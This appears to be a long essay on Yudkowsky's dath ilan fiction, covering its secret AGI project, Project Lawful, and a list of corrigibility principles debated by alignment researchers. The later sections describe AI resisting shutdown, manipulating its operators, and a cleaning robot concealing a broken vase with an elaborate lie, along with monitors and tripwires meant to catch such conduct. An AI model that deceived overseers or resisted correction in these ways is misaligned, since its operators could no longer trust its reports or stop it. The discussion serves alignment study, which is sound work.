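Kwa's conclusion therefore holds even if there is a moderate chance of revival by other means. One critic thought the forecast could be consistent with less than a 1% chance of alignment, but then dath ilan would need about a 97% chance of achieving revival without solving alignment. This isn't absurd for a civilization that can hold back AGI and spend thousands of years on neuroscience. But the brain is so complicated that it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident now without counting on powerful AI. Yudkowsky has confirmed what he had in mind, but the conversation in the story doesn't establish it.

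Another objection is that most traders in the market don't know about AGI, so they lack the most important fact about the future. If the Keepers outbid everyone, the price is just what the Keepers choose to announce. Kwa suggested that ordinary people might not trade against the Keepers, who know more, and another reader suggested that the Keepers have an internal market. Both replies make the 97% more credible as a forecast by well-informed people, but they also imply that the public market adds little.

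Betting on secret knowledge can also reveal the secret. A reader defended the Keepers by arguing that if dath ilan is about to speed up computing, preventing that matters more than keeping the secret. The Keepers' reputation exists so that they can give such a warning without explaining it. This argument works for blocking a policy, but it is a weaker reason for the Keepers to reveal their confidence about revival.

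Another problem with using markets for forecasts of this kind is that nobody can collect on a bet after everyone is dead. Suppose humanity dies out in 20% of futures, revives the preserved in 78%, and survives without reviving them in 2%. Traders who care only about money will ignore the futures where humanity dies out, because their winnings would be worthless there. They will price revival at 78/80, or 97.5%, although its real chance is 78%.

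Paying the pessimist in advance can fix this. In an example from a LessWrong discussion, Bob gives Alice $50,000 now, and she pays him $200,000 if the world still exists in five years. If they ignore interest, the bet favours Alice when she thinks the chance of survival is below 25%. The Keepers could also correct the price by betting on what they believe, whether or not they expect to collect. In the stories, the 97% is the true final probability, so the Keepers have presumably done something like this.

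### Could dath ilan keep the secret?

A critic of the AMA didn't see how a culture of transparency could coexist with a secret conspiracy to hold back technology. In a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business. Dath ilan could stop this only if every company agreed not to build better machines, and people would notice such an agreement.

Someone replied that Yudkowsky's character is an average man, and that average people on Earth haven't heard of many important ideas that specialists discuss among themselves, such as iterated embryo selection, a proposal for running several generations of genetic selection in a laboratory. If intellectuals agreed that a subject was dangerous, even people on the fringes might stop discussing it. This explains how an idea could stay obscure, but it doesn't deal with the chip makers, who gain by moving ahead whatever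 their reasons for competing. Dath ilan needs enforcement to restrain them, and in the later fiction it has a single world government, controls on technology and pervasive surveillance.

The slowdown itself would still be visible, and even the narrator of 2014 noticed it. Civilization can at best hide the reason, while a fifth of its smart people disappear from public life. If "smart" means the top 1% of a billion people, the project has about 2 million members at a time. For an even chance of no leaks in fifty years, each member's chance of leaking the secret would have to be about 1 in 140 million a year, and no training could make people that reliable.

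So dath ilan's secret has to survive leaks. Its people's attitude to infohazards helps, since someone who hears about AGI, or thinks of it independently, would go to a Keeper instead of publishing. One reader thought that a substantial number of dath ilani probably do this. The system depends more on the discretion of nearly everyone outside the project than on perfect silence within it.

But people with that much discretion might not need the secret. A reader who found the secrecy absurd asked why dath ilan doesn't tell its citizens that AGI is possible and dangerous, and then not build it. Its unusual ability to coordinate should help more with this than with keeping the secret. Open discussion would also let prediction markets forecast the danger and evaluate policies against it.

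The best case for secrecy is that one person can make a ban fail. If a billion people know about AGI and only one in 10 million decides to build it anyway, there are 100 attempts to stop. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake makes a similar argument about Earth. She suspects that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm by inspiring people to build it than good by frightening them, since one sufficiently capable builder is enough to kill everyone. She also thinks that if nobody spreads the news, those who work it out will tend to be more careful. This argument is stronger while the idea is still obscure. Once large companies are building AI, silence mostly keeps the information from people who might object.

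Secrecy also makes the project harder to check. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay about AI companies, argues that secret training makes it more likely that developers will lose control of an AGI or that a few people will gain too much power. Dath ilan has some protection against the second danger, because the Keepers and Governance balance each other and each year citizens rehearse overthrowing the government. But citizens can't judge a project they don't know about, and the Representatives approved this one without hearing the argument for it.

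### Yudkowsky's proposals for Earth

Yudkowsky doesn't think Earth could copy this policy. In an online discussion in September 2021, five months after the AMA, he said he had written about a world that shut down progress in its computer industry and made powerful computers only in one hidden base. He said Earth "was never going to go down that route". He thought that even a few cooperating laboratories would fail, because someone else would build AGI between three months and two years later, and aligning a system powerful enough to stop them would take longer than that.

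His later proposals nevertheless have a lot in common with dath ilan's policy. Like the highest Keeper, he wants a worldwide halt, limits on computing and enough surveillance to enforce them. He and Soares made the case for this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that OpenAI and other large AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. They call for an international treaty to stop this. Advanced chips would have to be kept where inspectors can monitor them, and they suggest limiting anyone outside the system to about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

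The main difference from dath ilan is that they argue for a halt in public and give their reasons. They have little choice if they want a treaty. Dath ilan has one government, so it can order a halt without reassuring anyone. On Earth, a country willing to stop if its rivals do needs to see that they have stopped, which requires published limits and inspections. Inspectors would have something to look for, because large groups of AI chips use a lot of electricity and chip factories are hard to hide. Improvements in software are much harder to detect.

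Enforcement is also a different problem for rival states than for dath ilan. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. Dath ilan has no foreign power to threaten, and its Representatives could pass the highest Keeper's programme in a closed session. A treaty needs the agreement of governments that don't trust one another, and in democracies it also has to stay in force after elections.

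Yudkowsky does favour secrecy about how to build AGI. In the 2021 discussion he wanted researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to be able to share results only within small groups without losing promotions or pay. He expected secrets shared among 150 employees to leak, if only through cheerful conversations over a beer. He also doubted that public fear would help. He thought it might delay AGI by three months or two years, and that officials might respond by trying to build AGI first so that it would be in good hands. His public campaign for a treaty runs that risk too, since a government that believes AI is powerful enough to kill everyone may decide it can't let a rival have it.

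## What did the later fiction add, and how was it judged?

The Keepers, the secret project and the 97% forecast all come from glowfic, collaborative fiction written as a thread on an internet forum. Each author plays one or more characters and posts what they say, think and do. Each post shows the character's name, the author's username and a small portrait that changes with the character's mood and is sometimes the whole reply. Most threads have a fixed set of authors, according to Glowfic Wiki, and there is a tradition of "selftopias", fictional worlds in which the author's own temperament or philosophy is normal. The premise that the median dath ilani is Yudkowsky therefore follows a common practice in glowfic, and is less vain than it may look to a newcomer.

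Yudkowsky writes glowfic under the name Iarwain. In his longest thread, he plays the visitor from dath ilan, and a co-author plays most of the world where the visitor lands, much as a game master would. Unlike in the AMA, someone else decides whether a dath ilani's plan works. But no co-author tests dath ilan itself in this way, which appears mostly in the visitors' memories.

### Thellim, Merrin and Keltham

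The stories began within about a year of the AMA. Yudkowsky wrote two of the earliest, both about Thellim, with an author called Alicorn. In *a dath ilani matchmaker in King Randale's court*, Thellim arrives in a fantasy world where some people can speak mind to mind. She is puzzled when a man thinks "sapling" at her and she understands. Two brains store their ideas of a tree in different networks and perhaps in different formats, so she reasons that something must be finding points they share and working out the code from those. In *but hurting people is wrong*, she lands in a different world, and part of the story is set in dath ilan. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilani sandboxes* marks both threads as in progress, though Yudkowsky and Ravid count the second as complete.

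The same wiki page lists stories about Merrin, a dath ilani emergency medic whom the author Swimmer963 plays. One follows a patient through ten days of intensive care after he nearly drowns. The page warns that the story's version of dath ilan is "dubiously canonical" and that it constantly, if indirectly, comments on Earth's hospitals.

The main work is *Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Lintamande and, later, a few others. In its first book, *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, a young dath ilani named Keltham, who is a little cleverer than average and noticeably more selfish, dies in a plane crash. He wakes up in Cheliax, a poor medieval country ruled by Hell, in a world that Lintamande adapted from the role-playing game Pathfinder. Keltham sets out to start an industrial revolution. The government assigns Carissa Sevar, a military wizard,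 and a group of other agents to learn as much science from him as they can before he discovers what sort of country he is helping.

The story passed a million words in 2022. It now has an ending and runs to about 1.8 million words. One reader finished it in a month and a half by reading around three hours a day. Readers have made ebooks, and others are producing a free audiobook with AI-generated voices.

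The ending depends on Yudkowsky's decision theory. The gods of Keltham's new world all know it, so they ignore threats, and they can check whether someone is bluffing. They will bargain only with a person who would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is. If Keltham values the present world at −10, because so many of its people go to Hell for eternal torture, and values destruction at 0, he would destroy it even if he had no one to influence. Someone who values the present world at 2 would be threatening an outcome he considers worse just to gain leverage, and the gods would refuse to deal with him. Keltham makes himself a minor god, builds weapons from physics that nobody else there knows, and gets Hell shut down.

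Nethys, the god of knowledge, wants Keltham to succeed but doesn't prefer destruction himself. If Nethys caused the success, the other gods would treat Keltham as his pawn and refuse to negotiate. So Nethys never removes an obstacle until Keltham has shown he could overcome it alone.

This test has an awkward consequence for deterrence. A reviewer on LessWrong gave the example of the Eisenhower administration, which threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. The administration presumably didn't prefer nuclear war to losing half a city, so by the gods' test it was making a threat, and Soviet leaders with a dath ilani education should have ignored it. Yudkowsky approves of both deterrence and ignoring threats, but the reviewer doubted that anyone had worked out the mathematics that distinguishes deterrence from the threats to be ignored. One commenter pointed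 out that the distinction can't be a moral one, since decision theory is meant to work for agents with any goals.

### Lawfulness

"Lawful" in Pathfinder is a moral alignment, the opposite of "chaotic". In Keltham's lectures it means thinking and acting in line with valid logic, probability, expected utility and coordination. He regards these as one structure that holds for any mind in any world, so he starts an industrial revolution by teaching logic.

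The argument for the middle two is that a clever opponent can lead anyone who breaks the rules into a certain loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains and 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't, so she spends 120 and gets back 100. Or suppose a man prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay 1 each time to swap a fruit for one he prefers. After three trades he has the fruit he started with and is 3 poorer.

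Coordination is harder to fit into this pattern, because people must first agree on what is fair. Dath ilani children learn about this through a game in which pairs solve puzzles and divide 12 "jellychips". Some puzzles make one child work much harder than the other, and somebody suggests dividing the chips in proportion to effort. One reader worked out why this is wrong by dath ilan's own standard, the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they add to every possible group. If one child needs 3 chips to make up for their effort and the other needs 1, together they gain 8 chips beyond that. Neither could gain anything alone, so each should come out 4 ahead, with 7 chips for the first child and 5 for the second. Dividing by effort gives them 9 and 3, which leaves them 6 and 2 ahead.

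Keltham also has a rule for responding to people who offer less than a fair share. Suppose one person proposes how to divide 10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the fair split is 5 each and the proposer tries to keep 6, the other person should accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The proposer then gets slightly less than 5 on average, which is worse than making a fair offer, but two people who honestly disagree a little about fairness will still usually make a deal. If the proposer tries to keep 8, the chance of acceptance must be below five in eight.

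A commenter objected that the Shapley value isn't a law in the same sense as the rules of probability. It is the only solution that satisfies a particular set of conditions, but someone can reject one of those conditions and hold another notion of fairness without exposing himself to a guaranteed loss. The reviewer conceded the point. Another reader used a parody to show a problem with the Shapley value. If Keltham and Cheliax can produce a million diamonds together, each gets half. If a devil holds a veto over the agreement, all three are necessary and each gets a third. Hell can then increase its share by giving a veto to every devil on a large committee. With 98 such devils, Keltham's share falls to 1%. This part of Law looks more like an unfinished research programme than a theorem, because the rule rewards a group for splitting into more parties and needs some further protection against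 that.

Keltham's account of revolution relies on a simpler kind of coordination. If a tyranny arose in dath ilan, he says, people would wait for a date that everyone would think of independently, such as a solar eclipse or the end of the year, and all rise at once. This solves the investment game from earlier, because the date gives each person reason to expect the others to act. A reader asked why the tyrants wouldn't simply prepare for the eclipse, since they would think of it too. Another replied that few governments can withstand a whole population, and that soldiers often change sides, as they did in Russia in February 1917. The annual rehearsal presumably helps by showing everyone how many neighbours will turn up.

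### An average IQ of 143

Yudkowsky and Ravid put dath ilan's average IQ at 143 on Earth's scale, where about one person in 480 scores that high. Dath ilan reached that average through "heritage optimization," in which the government has, for an unknown number of generations, paid some people to have more children.

Suppose the subsidies raise the average parent, counting each parent once per child, to 3 points above their generation's average, and children inherit half of that advantage. The average then rises by 1.5 points a generation. By this rough calculation, it would take about 29 generations, or more than 700 years, to rise from 100 to 143. If the subsidies were twice as effective, it would take about 360 years.

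Some readers found dath ilan less inspiring when they learned this. One had thought of it as a dream of how Earth could be if a few things had gone differently, but said it now felt "a bit more like a Mary Sue world", after the stock character who is implausibly good at everything. Another compared it to a joke that the plan for the perfect revolution in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* begins with living on the Moon and finding an all-seeing sentient computer.

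The disappointed reader later softened a little, reasoning that the intelligence was itself a result of coordination and that dath ilan shows what Earth might have become if it had started such a programme several centuries ago. The reply has some merit, because the people who began the programme had ordinary abilities, and they and their descendants had to keep supporting something that would bring little benefit in their own lifetimes. But it also implies that no one alive now could achieve the same result, whereas a country could build tunnels or change its taxes within a few decades.

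Readers also argued about whether the policy was acceptable. A defender stressed that dath ilan pays intelligent and altruistic people to have more children and doesn't stop anyone else from having them. The story leaves the question open, too. Keltham resents that the government didn't want to pay him to have children, and his resentment is central to the plot. He is free to become a father at his own expense, but he knows that officials would prefer a future with fewer people like him, which is insulting even though no one is coerced.

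### How to build a machine that accepts correction

The stories' most direct contribution to AI research is a list of rules for corrigibility, which means that an AI system doesn't resist correction or shutdown. The researchers of dath ilan's secret project have worked out how to build a limited AI for a single task in an emergency. They haven't built it because they believe that anyone who builds a bomb has no right to be surprised when it explodes, whatever the safeguards.

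Yudkowsky's *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a reposting of the passage, has sixteen principles. These are the main ones:

| Principle | What it requires | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Taskishness | A task with limits on time, space and effort | An enchanted broom fills a cauldron and goes on to flood the workshop |
| Mild optimization | Stop at the first adequate solution | A hard search finds an extreme solution that breaks other things |
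| Bounded utility and probability | Score outcomes from 0 to 1, and raise an alarm if a plan depends on chances below one in a million | A tiny chance of something enormous takes over the decision |
| Low impact | Change little beyond what the task needs | Damage that the operators forgot to forbid |
| Myopia | Use a separate copy for each stage of the work, none looking past its own stage | Long-range plans |
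| Separate questioners | Have a different system answer yes-or-no safety questions | The planner shapes its plans to pass its own safety check |
| Conservatism | Use an ordinary banana if it will do, rather than an engineered one | Surprises |
| Conceptual legibility | Do the intermediate work in concepts the operators already have | The machine has to persuade people that they understand it |
| Whitelisting | Specify what is allowed, not what is forbidden | Dangers that nobody listed |
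| Abortability | Put an off-switch in every plan and everything the machine builds | A broom with an off-switch animates other brooms without one |
| Behaviorism | Don't model other minds | A hostile mind influences the machine through the machine's model of it |
| Domaining | Learn only what the task needs and keep subjects apart | The machine thinks about its operators while designing equipment |

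A few other rules concern the machine itself. It must have no conscious experience, because it would be wrong to treat a conscious being this way. It also shouldn't contain a full description of what its makers value. A description that lets a machine maximize everything people care about also lets it minimize those things, and a single sign error could turn one into the other.

The rule about probabilities shows how the principles work together. If a machine can assign unlimited importance to an outcome, a one-in-a-trillion chance of something a quadrillion times as important as its task outweighs the task by a factor of 1,000. If scores must fall between 0 and 1, an event with less than a one-in-a-million chance can change a plan's value by at most a millionth.

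Other principles are much easier to name than to implement. A machine told to minimize its impact might try to freeze the universe in place, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies so that the cure has no further effects. The narrator says that designing a machine that neither resists its off-switch nor manipulates people into pressing it "presents no challenge at all" to dath ilan, but Yudkowsky and three colleagues found only a partial solution in a 2015 paper on the problem. The passage explains why a solution would be useful, but like the AMA's weaker answers, it avoids the difficulty by assigning the problem to more capable people.

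Unlike the others, the final principle describes a machine that understands corrigibility in general and would invent any safeguard its makers had forgotten. The passage calls this "anapartistic reasoning". Dath ilan's researchers wouldn't try it in a hurry, because it is harder to define than anything else on the list.

### What alignment researchers did with the list

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) challenged readers to write a better list of corrigibility principles before he published his own. He said he had written his list in an afternoon and had invented nearly all the principles of this kind himself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a list was the wrong approach and that researchers should look for what makes a system corrigible.

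Christiano's example is a robot that breaks a vase while cleaning. It can tell the owner, say nothing, make a feeble attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and maintain an elaborate lie. The owner would rate the first three in that order, from best to worst, but would rate the last highest because they would notice nothing wrong. Honest behaviour and successful deception both score well, while the clumsy deception between them scores badly. Christiano thinks this makes corrigibility a natural category that a system might learn, though he doesn't claim that the low scores for clumsy deception would reliably keep a machine honest. A machine that can plan the whole deception in advance doesn't need to try the clumsy version first.

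Jan Kulveit, another researcher, accepted the challenge and wrote fifteen principles in about 40 minutes. They include using tripwires and small external watchdog systems, and giving the machine the final goal of ceasing to exist. One critic thought this goal would give the machine a reason to destroy the world, to keep anyone from ever rebuilding the machine. But another commenter called Kulveit's list the best so far, which is some evidence against the idea that only Yudkowsky could produce one. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a 2023 expansion of the list, takes its definition of the problem from the story.

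The story's clearest influence was on Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI. Around 2015 he had come to think that corrigibility was hard and perhaps impossible. Reading the story in 2023 started him thinking about it again, and conversations with colleagues and an older essay by Christiano encouraged him further. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, which is close to the principle dath ilan's researchers would leave out. Harms believes that one simple idea generates most of the list and is easier to train into a machine than the separate rules. A commenter on his work preferred to keep the rules as well, in case the central idea turned out slightly wrong and the machine was about to do something terrible because of it.

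Harms added conceptual legibility to his own list after finding it in the story. He rejects behaviorism, though, because a machine that can't model what its operator means can't tell whether "shut down" is an order or part of an explanation of what to do on hearing those words. The story revived his interest and gave him something to argue with, but it didn't give him a method.

In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms argued for an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be, but he also called his plan extremely dangerous. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that the plan would make a superintelligent machine behave better on an early attempt. Harms has also written about the problem in *Red Heart*, a thriller novel about a secret Chinese government AI project.

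### Is it any good?

LessWrong's moderators curated a long review of *planecrash*, so about 30,000 people received the review by email. The reviewer most admired the characters' competence. They all think hard about how to get what they want and how others will respond, whereas much fiction relies on characters losing their temper or running into a dark forest alone. The queen of Cheliax, an unhinged tyrant with a talent for torture, is often annoyed at how badly other people do their jobs. The reviewer's favourite character was Carissa, whom Lintamande writes.

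Another reader thought the review made Cheliax sound too sane. The country's two most powerful people supervise Keltham's project personally, because he has so much to offer and will leave if they mistreat him. Once he and Carissa are gone, the project falls apart. In ordinary times the regime punishes people for thinking honestly, so hardly anyone does. On this reading, Cheliax illustrates *Inadequate Equilibria* better than it illustrates universal competence, because its incentives discourage capable people from using their abilities.

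The reviewer also valued the story as the clearest account of Yudkowsky's philosophy, from logic and probability to government, but thought it fell short of the near-mathematical certainty it claims. The reviewer later compared it to a macroeconomic theory, which sometimes predicts well, rather than a theory in physics. The reviewer conceded that Yudkowsky had designed the fictional gods so that his decision theory and corrigibility would matter, so a plan that works on them might not work on anyone else.

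The most common complaint is length. One reader, who had spent 16 months on a podcast about a 1.6-million-word novel, gave up on *planecrash* after 200,000 words. He estimated that they contained about as much plot as 25,000 words of an ordinary novel. Glowfic tends to run long because its writers are partly trying to entertain each other, don't know where the story is going and can't go back to tighten earlier scenes. Some fans would cut *planecrash* by half or two thirds. Another reader, who finished it in a month and a half, wouldn't have wanted it shorter, apart from a few side chapters, and thought the portraits were important to its feel. Others found the format nearly unreadable.

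The sexual content also puts people off. Yudkowsky's announcement warned that the story was not for children and that it included deliberately harmful sadomasochism, which Cheliax uses to make people hurt each other and so damn themselves. In dath ilan, the whole subject of sadomasochism is an infohazard. Glowfic Wiki explains that the numbers of sadists and masochists there are extremely unequal, so many people who discovered such a taste would presumably never find a partner. *I compiled a ebook of Project Lawful for ebook readers* offers an edition limited to chapters without explicit material, but one reader who loved the book still hesitates to recommend it.

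Since few people will read 1.8 million words for the lessons, some have tried to extract them. In *Insights from Dath Ilan*, Udell (2022) collected excerpts and analyses on subjects from the rule of law to advice for entrepreneurs, for people who didn't plan to read the story. Someone else offered $300 for a successful adaptation but later lost enthusiasm. Opponents of the idea say the lessons can't be separated from the story, because readers have to watch characters they care about try a principle, fail with it and try again. A reader who spent much of 2025 on the story similarly said that it conveys many of its ideas about AI through the plot without ever stating them.

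The results so far favour extracting at least some of it. *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, an excerpt that Yudkowsky posted himself, has 343 points on the list that Yudkowsky and Ravid keep, about twice as many as the AMA. Udell's post of the corrigibility passage has 78 points, more than any of his other posts there. Readers can understand both excerpts without knowing who Keltham is. The lesson about threats is much harder to extract, because a reader needs to know what the gods can check, what Keltham prefers and why Nethys mustn't help him.
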